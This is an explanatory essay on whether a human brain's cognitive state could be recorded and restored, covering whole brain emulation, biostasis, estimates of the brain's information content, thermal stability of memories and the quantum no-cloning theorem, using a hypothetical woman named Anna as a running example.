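# Could a Human Brain's Cognitive State Be Saved and Restored? The Physical Arguments and the Question of Identity

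## What it would mean to save and restore a mind

A person's memories, character and passing thoughts depend on the physical state of the brain. If someone could record that state in enough detail and later restore it to working form, the person's mental life might continue from where it stopped. "Mind uploading" and "whole brain emulation" refer to a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain. "Biostasis" refers to preserving people, or only their brains, in the hope of reviving them later. Nobody has restored a human mind by either route, and whether anyone ever could is disputed.

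Suppose a laboratory records the brain of a woman named Anna, who remembers her childhood, speaks Portuguese, and is deciding between fish and pasta for dinner. A year later, something built or revived from the record wakes up. One can ask whether it remembers her childhood and speaks Portuguese, and also whether it continues deciding about dinner. Tests of memory and skill may not settle whether it is Anna or only somebody very like her.

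### Three claims

Anna can return only if the relevant information in her brain is finite, some process can read it out, and some process can make it run again. Any one of these conditions could fail while the other two hold.

The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that whole brain emulation assumes that a finite number of functionally relevant features and processes is enough to describe all human behaviour. If some continuous quantity in the brain, such as a voltage, mattered to an unlimited number of decimal places, no finite record would be enough.

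Even finite information might be out of reach, because measuring the brain could disturb or destroy it before the record was complete. Present methods face a mild version of this problem. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that no one has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while resolving individual signals. Detailed wiring maps come from dead brains that researchers have chemically fixed and cut into thin slices.

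It might also be possible to store a complete record of a brain without knowing how to run it. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that running it would require the low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but no theory of how the parts together produce intelligence. The rules do have to be right, however, and a wiring map does not supply them.

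All three claims are about what is possible in principle, meaning with any technology that known physics allows, however much it costs and however long it takes to develop. The lack of a good enough scanner in 2026 is therefore no objection, though a law of physics that ruled out such a scanner would be a very serious one. Today's failures matter only to the extent that they show whether the obstacle is physical law or current technology.

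### Reviving, duplicating and modelling

The thing that wakes a year later could be Anna's own brain, a physical duplicate of it, or a computer running a model of it, and each option has different requirements.

Reviving the same tissue doesn't seem to require reading out its state, since the tissue is its own record. This applies to what McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, call provably reversible preservation, or suspended animation, which is not yet possible for humans. They contrast it with preserving the brain's structure by methods that no one can now reverse, and leaving the repair to future technology. That approach does require reading out the brain's state, because whoever repairs a damaged brain has to work out what it was like before the damage. If so much structure is lost that even a repaired brain would not be the original person's, the loss is called information-theoretic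 death.

Making a physical duplicate requires a full record and some means of putting matter in the right places, but no theory of which details are important, because a sufficiently fine copy includes them all. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a one-to-one material copy would meet every standard of success they list, except possibly personal identity, but that it would be far more detailed than necessary.

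A computer model does need the theory, because someone has to decide what to represent and what to leave out, and a wrong choice might not show at first. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain as a system whose state *x* changes by a rule *f*, so that the next state is *f*(*I*, *x*), where *I* is the sensory input. A model with its own state and rule *F* simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states.

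Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely generate a plausible but made-up answer, whereas an emulation would draw on the memory itself or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Good imitation over a limited range of questions is therefore weak evidence that anyone has saved a mind.

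Kent notes that even a correct emulation might not be conscious unless one accepts functionalism, the view that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness whatever the material. This doubt is weaker for a duplicate made of living tissue, and it barely applies if Anna's own brain is restarted.

### The working parts of a brain

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. Textbooks usually give their number as 86 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion. Each neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Membrane proteins called ion channels open to let charged atoms through and close to block them, and many of these channels respond to the voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, channels open in a rapid cascade and produce a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about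 a thousandth of a second and travels along the cell's output fibre.

The spike affects other cells at synapses, the junctions between neurons. At most synapses, it triggers the release of a chemical that acts on channels in the receiving cell and makes that cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience can strengthen or weaken them. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin act more diffusely, changing how readily whole populations of neurons fire and how easily their synapses change. The same wiring can therefore behave differently in a drowsy brain and an alert one.

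This is the minimum, and it may not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues say a faithful model might also have to include, among other things, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, direct electrical junctions between neurons and the diffusion of signalling molecules. They regard the choice of what to include as purely empirical.

### Current thoughts and old memories

Some of what Anna's brain contains at noon is activity, meaning which neurons are firing, the voltages across their membranes, and the chemicals moving between them. The rest is structure that would outlast a pause in the activity, such as which neurons connect to which and how strongly.

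Anna's indecision about dinner seems to be a form of brain activity. Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, found that activity in a region just above the eyes switches rapidly between representing the values of the available options, in patterns that predict the choice. This switching appears to help produce the choice. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*, researchers passed a current through this region while a monkey was considering one option, and the monkey became more likely to pick the other. The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa thinks the same circuit is at work when people choose between dishes on a menu. If so, a record of Anna's half-made decision would have to capture a pattern that may last only a fraction of a second.

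Her childhood memories are probably stored in the structure of her brain. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, 70.5 percent of whom agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. This is only expert opinion, and fewer than one in eight of the people invited took part.

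The distinction between activity and structure is less clear for information that a brain holds for only a few seconds. In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) showed monkeys a spot in one of eight positions for a twentieth of a second, made them wait about a second and a half, and rewarded them for looking to where it had been. During the task, the team recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The firing carried the position only in bursts averaging about 190 milliseconds, separated by gaps of about 150 milliseconds in which firing fell back to its resting rate and the position could no longer be decoded from it. During the gaps, which neurons tended to fire just after which others still varied with the position. The researchers take this as a sign that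 short-lived changes in synapses were holding the memory.

They inferred those changes from the timing of spikes and did not observe the synapses directly. On the other side, *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* cites findings that animals make more errors on trials in which sustained firing weakens. Both mechanisms may well operate. A record of structure alone would therefore probably keep Anna's taste for fish but lose most of her noon deliberation, though a detailed enough one might preserve traces of what she had just been thinking.

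### What counts as carrying on

How much that loss matters depends on what we require of the restored brain. The strictest requirement is exact continuation, which means that the restored brain does precisely what the original would have done. If Anna would have pictured the fish, remembered the price, and settled on pasta at four minutes past twelve, her successor must do the same. Since the successor wakes in another room a year later, we have to compare its behavior with what Anna would have done given the same sights and sounds.

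Statistical continuation requires only that the restored brain have the same probability of each outcome as the original. If Anna at noon had a 70 percent chance of ordering the fish, the restored brain must have a 70 percent chance too, and the restoration hasn't failed if it orders the pasta. Sandberg and Bostrom adopt a standard of this sort. They accept that noise or chaos may make an emulation diverge from the original, but require its behaviour to stay within the range expected of the original under the same disturbances. If a model's errors were smaller than the brain's own noise, its behaviour would be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. The standard is hard to check because Anna lives through that Tuesday only once and nobody can observe the 70 percent probability directly.

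Psychological continuation is looser still. The restored brain keeps Anna's memories, character, skills and intentions. It may have lost the whole train of thought about dinner and have to start over, but it does so as someone who likes fish, remembers a bad plate of pasta in Lisbon, and still means to eat with her sister at eight. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for emulating an individual brain comes close to this, since it requires the model to retain most of the original's memories and skills. It also requires the model's activity to resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, but a fairly poor copy could meet that requirement.

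Exact continuation may not be well defined. If some events in the brain are truly random, there may be no fact about what Anna would have done next. Computer emulation can obscure this difficulty. In a thought experiment of Kent's, programmers draw all of an emulation's random inputs from one list prepared in advance, so every run with the same list unfolds identically. This agreement between runs would not make them match the biological brain, whose random events did not come from the list.

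Many disagreements about saving minds arise because people apply different standards without saying so. For example, the argument that tiny disturbances make a brain's future unpredictable is an objection to exact continuation. It is compatible with the reply that patients wake from anaesthesia as themselves, which is a defence of psychological continuation.

### How much smaller the cognitive state is

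A brain's microstate is its complete physical state, down to every particle. Its cognitive state is the part of the microstate that affects what the person remembers, thinks, feels and does. Almost everyone agrees that the cognitive state is smaller than the microstate, and most of the dispute is about how much smaller. If the cognitive state is a pattern of connections and their strengths plus a snapshot of activity, recording it would require better microscopes and sensors. If it includes the exact motion of every molecule, heat and the limits that quantum physics places on measurement become obstacles.

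A gas shows how large the gap can be. A litre of air at room temperature contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Yet three numbers are enough to calculate its pressure, which is very nearly *NkT*/*V*, where *N* is the number of molecules, *T* the temperature, *V* the volume and *k* Boltzmann's constant. Swapping the velocities of any two molecules would not measurably change the pressure. Physicists call this scale separation, meaning that large-scale behaviour can be described accurately without tracking the smaller-scale details.

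Sandberg and Bostrom give turbulence as a case where, unlike in a gas at rest, scale separation fails, because small eddies keep feeding into large ones. Engineers can still estimate the average drag on a wing without following each eddy, but they cannot predict where a given eddy will be in a minute. The size of the cognitive state therefore depends partly on the standard of continuation, since a detail that does not affect the probabilities of Anna's choices may still decide which dish she picks.

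Sandberg and Bostrom treat scale separation in the brain as a key assumption, and concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if scale separation fails at every level. They cite an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. This is evidence against using any record so coarse that it averages over neighbouring neurons, but it does not show that single molecules matter in the same way. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, participants put the necessary detail between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside each compartment of a cell.

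Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru reject the idea that the brain divides into neat levels. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), Milinkovic describes the brain as "scale-inseparable": ion channels, dendrites (a neuron's input branches), circuits and whole-brain rhythms all act on one another, so changing the physical implementation changes the computation. If that is correct, a modeller cannot copy the brain's algorithm and ignore the tissue that runs it. But coupling between levels comes in degrees. Ion channels shape what a circuit does, and a record that omitted them would be poor. That does not mean the record must include every random jolt to each channel, just as the pressure of a gas does not depend on which molecule last hit the wall. The objection also applies mainly to conventional digital models. *From cacophony to hierarchy*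 (2026) notes that Milinkovic and Aru allow that a non-biological system with the right kind of organisation might be conscious. A revived brain or a close physical duplicate would already have that organisation.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much physical detail would have to be saved, even for long-term memory alone. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked them whether one could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its biomolecules; 45.6 percent agreed and 32.1 percent disagreed. Asked what else might be needed, 46.5 percent chose measurements of changing neural activity and only 5.2 percent chose quantum-level properties. Most thought that reading the memory would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, but that atomic-level detail could be ignored. Even if the cognitive state includes those biomolecules,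 it contains far less information than the microstate. A single protein contains thousands of atoms in constant thermal motion, and a list of proteins and their locations would omit nearly all of that motion, along with the position of every water molecule in the brain.

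## How much information there is, and what heat does to it

The basic unit of information is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. Figures for the human brain range from about 10⁹ to about 10⁴² bits, mostly because they measure different things.

### The physical limits

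Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, discusses a limit that he proposed in 1981 on the entropy of any object. Entropy, expressed in bits, is the information someone would need to pin down an object's microstate if they knew only its large-scale properties, such as temperature and volume. The argument for the limit imagines dropping the object into a black hole. The object's entropy vanishes from the outside world, and the black hole grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy. If the object had packed too much entropy into too little size and energy, the total entropy of the universe would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics (in a version extended to black holes) forbids. The resulting limit is

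S ≤ 2πER/ħc,

where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, E is its total energy, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits.

E includes the energy equivalent of the object's mass, mc², which for a 1.5-kilogram brain is about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules. The worked example in Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound* treats the brain as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. With these inputs, 2πER/ħc is about 1.8 × 10⁴², so the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

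This number is enormous but finite, so no voltage in the brain can matter to an unlimited number of decimal places. Bekenstein states the bound for complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak. Anna's brain exchanges blood and heat with the rest of her, but drawing the sphere around her whole body still gives a finite number, though a larger one.

Physicists still discuss what the bound limits. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, regard the idea that it limits information in general as folklore. They show that an exotic quantum resource called the zero-bit need not obey the bound when the receiver of a message, but not the sender, is confined to a region. Ordinary information that can be read out by measurements within a region does obey a bound of this kind, and a stored record would consist of ordinary information. Whether a brain also contains quantum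 information that no measurement could capture is a separate question that depends on the no-cloning theorem.

Matter at everyday temperatures holds far less information than Bekenstein's limit allows. A more realistic count of the brain's microstates comes from its thermodynamic entropy, which should be close to that of the same mass of water. Standard tables give liquid water an entropy of about 70 joules per kelvin per mole, so 1.5 kilograms, or 83 moles, has about 5,800 joules per kelvin. One bit corresponds to k ln 2, or 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. The brain's entropy is therefore about 6 × 10²⁶ bits, or 12 bits for each of 5 × 10²⁵ water molecules.

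Counting molecules gives a similar answer. Gwern's *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reproduces a table in which Sandberg and Bostrom allow 31 bytes to record the type, position, velocity and state of each of 10²⁵ molecules, for a total of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ bits.

Very little of this information can have anything to do with Anna's mind. Warming 1.5 kilograms of water by one degree at body temperature raises its entropy by about 20 joules per kelvin, or 2 × 10²⁴ bits. A mild fever therefore adds about that much information to the description of her brain without adding any memories.

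### What the synapses could hold

If long-term memory consists mainly of which neurons connect and how strongly, the relevant amount of information is far smaller. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how finely the brain adjusts synapse strength. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue about six micrometres across from a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. Many synapses there sit on spines, small bulbs on a neuron's input branches, and larger spines generally have stronger synapses.

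Occasionally one neuron's output fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both spines have had the same history of signals from both cells, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain adjusts spine size. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the standard deviation within a pair was typically 8.3 percent of the average size, while spines in general varied sixty-fold. That range has room for about 26 sizes if an ideal observer is to tell each from its neighbours 69 percent of the time, so each synapse could store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). A stricter criterion of 76 percent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

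Seventeen pairs from one part of the rat brain are a small sample on which to base a figure for human brains. The calculation also assumes that all 26 sizes are equally common, and the average information per synapse would be lower if they were not. On the other hand, errors in the reconstruction could hide finer adjustments in size than Bartol and colleagues could measure.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, round the figure to 5 bits per synapse and multiply by 10¹⁴ synapses to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. The number of synapses is less certain than the bits per synapse. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, cites estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and this hundredfold range affects the total much more than whether a synapse holds 4.5 bits or 4.7.

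The synapse strengths are useless without a record of which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. The uncertainty about the number of neurons changes this by less than one bit. If the record lists the targets of each neuron in turn, each synapse needs about 36 bits for its target and 5 for its strength. The full record takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or around 500 terabytes, most of which is used to identify targets.

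A neuron can connect to only some other neurons, however, so the addresses contain less information than this. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* separates the information in a synapse's strength from the information in the choice of its target, and counts only the targets available to a new synapse. If a neuron could reach 10,000 others, for example, the choice would carry about 13 bits. The paper also distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read from the synapses and what the network itself can store and retrieve. A scanner would be like the ideal observer, so it might have to record many bits that the brain never uses as memory.

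More detailed records of a brain are larger. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) starts with a map that identifies only the paired neurons and their terminals, then considers maps that add each terminal's position and radius. In Sandberg and Bostrom's table, a network of spiking neurons takes 8,000 terabytes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits, assuming 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each. Recording the states and locations of protein complexes takes about 8 × 10²¹ bits. The raw images can be much larger than the map made from them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that scans of even small mammalian brains can reach an exabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits.

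### What people remember and do

Memory can also be estimated without counting parts of the brain. Merkle describes how Thomas Landauer did this in 1986, using experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music. Minutes or days later, they answered questions, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, designed to detect even a vague memory. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to allow for lucky or intelligent guesses. Landauer converted the difference in scores into bits and divided by the study time. He got about two bits per second for every kind of material, which adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes, over a lifetime.

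The conversion into bits is the doubtful step. According to *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019), Landauer treated each remembered picture as if the brain had stored it under a random code, then calculated how long the code must be to explain people's accuracy. This gives 10 to 14 bits per picture. But 14 bits might be enough to recognise a photograph of a beach and still be far too few to store what the person could say about it. The method also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer titled his 1988 reply to a critic *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

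Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of the information in an adult's knowledge of English depends heavily on the assumed code. They put the total at about 12.5 million bits, of which 12 million describe what words mean. They get the 12 million by assuming 40,000 words, each with a position in a 300-dimensional space at one bit per dimension. Other reasonable assumptions bring the total down to 0.8 million bits or up to 40 million.

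Zheng and Meister measure the rate at which people use information in behaviour. A skilled typist produces about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives a rate of about 10 bits per second. Someone who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded has taken in 65 bits, at about 12 bits per second. Other tasks in their survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. The senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second.

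Zheng and Meister use this rate to estimate the most a brain could learn in a lifetime. A person who absorbed 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. The human genome adds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. The total is about 5 gigabytes, roughly one ten-thousandth of their figure for synaptic capacity.

Restoring Anna may take more than 5 gigabytes, because a brain's wiring is also shaped by random events during development, which come from neither her genes nor her experience. Gwern lists such developmental noise among the things that made him who he is. The behavioural rate also depends on what the task treats as noise. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing the same key slightly harder does not count, because it leaves the text unchanged. Yet Anna's sister might recognise her by the way she hits the keys, so a record meant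 to preserve her manner would have to keep some of the variation that a typing test ignores.

In practice, a laboratory would have to record more than the shortest possible description of a brain. Even if 5 gigabytes would capture everything that makes Anna different from other people, nobody knows the code that would compress her brain to that size. Without that code, the laboratory would have to record her synapses and perhaps much else.

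The amount of information therefore doesn't determine how much it matters to a mind. Most of the 6 × 10²⁶ bits in the brain's microstate could be irrelevant to Anna's mind, while a few bits that a memory test never touches could be important to her. Storing 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷ bits is already an ordinary engineering problem, but storing 10²⁶ is not, so the difficulty of storing a cognitive state depends greatly on whether it includes the thermal motion of molecules.

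### How long a detail survives heat

Suppose a molecule can take either of two shapes, A and B, and the brain stores one bit by leaving it in one of them. To change shape, the molecule has to get over an energy barrier of height E. Its neighbours jostle it constantly, and at temperature T the chance that a particular jolt supplies enough energy is about exp(−E/kT). If a jolt arrives every t₀ seconds, the molecule changes shape at a rate of exp(−E/kT)/t₀, so on average it keeps its shape for

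t ≈ t₀ exp(E/kT).

For a small molecular rearrangement, t₀ is about 10⁻¹² seconds, the time scale of molecular vibrations. At body temperature, kT is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Because the barrier appears in an exponent, modest changes in its height greatly change how long a molecular arrangement lasts.

| Height of barrier | Average lifetime |
|---|---|
| 10 kT | 22 nanoseconds |
| 20 kT | 0.5 milliseconds |
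| 27 kT | 0.5 seconds |
| 40 kT | 2.7 days |
| 47 kT | about 10 years |
| 50 kT | about 160 years |

The value of t₀ is only approximate, but the result does not depend much on it. If jolts came a thousand times less often, a ten-year memory would still need a barrier of about 40 kT. A single hydrogen bond between two water molecules takes less than 10 kT to break, so heat breaks it almost immediately. A bond between two carbon atoms takes more than 100 kT and can easily outlast a person.

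Suppose Anna remembers something from when she was five. At every moment since then, her brain must have differed physically from the brain she would have had without that memory. That difference cannot be the position of a particular water molecule, because heat scrambles such positions in far less than a second. No detail that heat erases that quickly can carry an old memory by itself.

This excludes most of the microstate from the record of her past. It does not bring the count down to 10¹⁵ bits, because proteins and their arrangement can be much more stable than the motion of water, and Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for protein complexes is 8 × 10²¹. But many stable molecules in the brain may have nothing to do with memory, so a detail that survives heat is not necessarily relevant.

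The argument is also weaker for what Anna is thinking now. A detail has to last only half a second to contribute to a half-second thought, which requires an energy barrier of 27 kT instead of 47 kT. Even a detail that lasts a nanosecond might affect what she does next if it tips a neuron into firing, and measurements of noise in neurons give some evidence of how often that happens. The thermal argument therefore supports the possibility of psychological continuation but does not reduce the difficulties of exact continuation.

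### Refreshing and spreading information

The derivation assumes that nothing repairs the molecule after heat disturbs it, but some systems repair their own memories. A laptop's main memory holds each bit as an electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so a circuit keeps rereading and restoring it. Synapses may do something similar. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* models random changes in the number of receptors, the proteins that detect chemical signals at a synapse. These changes blur the pattern of synaptic strengths, and the cell has to use energy to counteract the blurring.

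This is a good objection to requiring 47 kT for every part of a memory, but repairing details that vanish in nanoseconds would take too much power. By Landauer's principle (named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, not the Landauer who measured memory), removing one bit of disorder takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A bit that heat scrambles every 22 nanoseconds would therefore need at least about 10⁻¹³ watts. Maintaining 6 × 10²⁶ such bits would take about 80 trillion watts, while a human brain uses about 20 watts.

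Repairing slower decay takes much less power. If each bit lasted one second without help, maintaining 10¹⁵ of them would need only about 3 microwatts at the theoretical minimum. The brain could well maintain memories this way, and a record of the brain would then have to include the states it maintains. Any repair mechanism must respond to a state before restoring it, so the state must have some effect on the molecules around it. If old memories depended on such repair, a long enough interruption of the brain's energy supply would erase them.

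A memory might instead be stored in a large group of molecules, none of which is stable. Large numbers alone do little to preserve it. Suppose N molecules all start in shape A and flip independently between A and B, each after an average time τ. After a time t, the surplus of A over B has shrunk to about N exp(−2t/τ), while the random scatter is about √N. The surplus becomes as small as the scatter after about (τ/4) ln N. With τ at 22 nanoseconds and 10²⁵ molecules, about as many as Sandberg and Bostrom count in a whole brain, this takes only about a third of a microsecond.

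Molecules that influence one another behave differently. In a bar magnet, each atom tends to line up with its neighbours, so heat can disturb single atoms without reversing the magnet. Reversing the whole group requires overcoming a much higher barrier than reversing one atom. The formula still applies, but E is now the barrier for the group. Similarly, a synapse could keep its strength while the cell replaces its molecules a few at a time, and experiments on molecular turnover test whether it does.

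Bartol and colleagues describe how unreliable synapses could still be precise. A synapse may release its chemical signal in response to only one spike in ten. To match the precision they found in spine sizes, such a synapse would have to average over about 1,300 spikes, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. They suggest that chemical processes inside the spine do average over periods of this length. If so, a record would need the synapse's resulting strength but could leave out the individual successes and failures that produced it.

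If a synapse's strength depends on a total over many molecules, saving a memory is easier in one respect, because independent errors in recording the molecules will partly cancel. But a method of preserving tissue could easily introduce a bias that affects all of them in the same direction, and those errors would not cancel.

### When preservation erases a difference

A feature that has survived forty years of body heat may not survive preservation. Suppose two synapses have spines of different sizes, and a chemical treatment shrinks both to the same size. Nobody could then tell from spine size which synapse was stronger, even with a better microscope, because the treatment has erased the difference.

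Under the fundamental laws of physics, the tissue and its surroundings together would still end up in a different microstate in each case, so the difference would not disappear completely. But it would now be spread across the motions of countless molecules in the fluid, the container and the air of the room, and no plausible technology could recover it. If this happened throughout Anna's brain, it would be information-theoretic death.

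The thermal argument does not answer this objection, because a barrier of 47 kT protects a detail against random thermal motion at body temperature but may not protect it from solvents, ice crystals or the enzymes that break down dying tissue. Each preservation method has to be tested to find out which differences it destroys.

A lost difference may still be recoverable if another feature carries the same information. Bartol and colleagues found that the volume of a spine's head closely correlates with the area of its receiving surface and with the number of packets of neurotransmitter ready for release on the other side of the synapse. If a treatment distorted the volume, the other two might still be used to estimate the synapse's original strength. But the length of a spine's neck was unrelated to the volume of its head, so one could not infer either from the other. Redundancy is also limited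 when several properties add up. If five kinds of ion channel jointly determine how readily a neuron fires, preserving only four of them may leave that readiness very uncertain.

Cooling can protect even fragile details, because it lowers kT. A state behind a barrier of 12 kT lasts about a sixth of a microsecond at body temperature. If the barrier didn't change, it would equal about 48 kT at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and the state would last roughly thirty years. But a whole brain takes far longer than a microsecond to cool, so the original state would be gone before the cold could preserve it.

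## Whether quantum physics forbids copying a brain

In principle, a scanner could measure the size of a synapse without changing it, but measuring a quantum state usually changes the state. In 1982, William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek went further, showing that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. If a person's cognitive state includes quantum states of this kind, even perfect equipment couldn't make a full backup of that person.

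### What the theorem rules out

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition of both, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the matching state, |0⟩ or |1⟩. Whoever measures it learns one bit and can no longer find out what α and β were.

Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would at least have to copy 0 and 1 correctly:

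|0⟩|blank⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|blank⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩.

Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a superposition of two inputs produces the same superposition of their outputs. The machine must therefore turn (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|blank⟩ into

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

But two copies of the original qubit would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These match only if αβ = 0, which means the qubit was already 0 or 1. If α and β are equal, an experimenter could tell the difference because the machine's two qubits would always give the same result when measured, while two real copies would give different results half the time.

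The machine does copy plain 0s and 1s perfectly, so the theorem doesn't prevent copying classical information. It doesn't prevent copying known states either, since anyone who knows α and β can prepare as many qubits in that state as they like. *Quantum uploads and fast minds* (Porter, 1997) pointed out that a universal copier could exist if bounded errors were allowed. For a single qubit, the best such machine makes two copies, each of which would pass a test for the original state five times out of six.

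Quantum teleportation moves an unknown state without copying it. The sender and receiver first share two entangled qubits, a pair with a joint state that neither qubit has alone. The sender measures the unknown qubit together with her half of the pair, in a way that reveals nothing about α or β. She sends the receiver the result, which is one of four possibilities, as two ordinary bits. The receiver uses them to choose one of four corrections, which puts his half of the pair in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The sender's measurement has already destroyed the original, so two copies never exist.

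Even if Anna's mind depended on unknown quantum states, then, a laboratory could in principle move her to another place, or hold the states in a quantum memory for a year and put them back. It couldn't keep a spare copy of those states, however. Restarting her own brain involves no copying, though any quantum states that mattered would have to survive the pause.

### Aaronson's argument

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson works out how the no-cloning theorem might make a mind impossible to copy. He considers the idea worth investigating but does not claim it is true.

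Most reasons to doubt that a brain could be copied are practical, such as the number of synapses or the fragility of living tissue. One can imagine technology that overcomes them, such as a swarm of microscopic robots that measures every synapse. Only a physical law could rule out copying by any technology, and the only known candidate is the rule against copying unknown quantum states. Classical information would not create such an obstacle, even deep inside a neuron, because someone might be able to read it without disturbing it.

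A quantum state that can't be copied matters to Anna only if it affects what she does. It could do so through chaos. If a microscopic event opens one ion channel, which makes a neuron fire, which in turn makes other neurons fire, then a single quantum state might determine whether she orders the fish. How strongly the cortex amplifies such events has to be measured.

Ordinary quantum randomness is not enough for Aaronson's purpose, because quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to it. A restored brain could have the same probabilities as the original, and statistical continuation requires only that. He therefore appeals to Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which cannot be given agreed probabilities. He calls a qubit a freebit if it remains uncertain in this way even under the most complete physical description possible. The uncertainty would have to go back to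 the initial state of the universe, for which we may have no probabilities. If freebits affected Anna's decisions, her chance of ordering the fish would not be 70 percent or any other number, so a restored brain would have no probability to match. Freebits would threaten psychological continuation much less, since a restored Anna who chose differently at dinner could still remember Lisbon and like fish.

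A qubit must meet strict conditions to play this role. No earlier macroscopic record may reveal its state. Aaronson considers light from a laser whose settings have drifted in some unknown way. Even if freebits caused the drift, the light itself contains no Knightian uncertainty, because someone could have examined the laser without disturbing it and worked out what it would emit. Amplification must also be fast enough, since a qubit that takes a month to affect a neuron cannot influence a decision made today. Finally, the qubit must not have side effects that reveal its state before the decision.

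These conditions make the picture falsifiable. It would be wrong if a machine could scan people without harming them and then predict their choices with probabilities that proved accurate over many trials. It would also be wrong if physicists traced the relevant noise in the brain to sources that anyone could have measured beforehand, or if amplification were too slow.

### The weather and the gerbil

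Aaronson discusses the objection that the weather is also chaotic. A disturbance as small as a butterfly's wingbeat can eventually determine whether a storm occurs, yet few people would conclude that the atmosphere has free will or an identity that nobody can copy.

He replies that the weather's unpredictability is probably the ordinary, probabilistic kind. Suppose a supercomputer has measured the atmosphere as finely as quantum mechanics allows and predicts a 23 percent chance of a storm in Shanghai on some day next year. Adding a butterfly might change whether that storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23 percent, which already averages over countless other small disturbances, and it would not change how often storms occur. Neurons, however, have thresholds for firing. Most molecular changes in a brain make no difference to which neurons fire, but a few might push a critical neuron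 over its threshold and so change the probability of a decision, and a bad decision can affect the rest of somebody's life.

This reply is plausible but incomplete. In a neuron near its firing threshold, heat constantly jostles every ion channel, which may far outweigh the influence of one qubit. A threshold lets a tiny disturbance have a large effect, but that does not show that a freebit would noticeably change the odds of the neuron firing.

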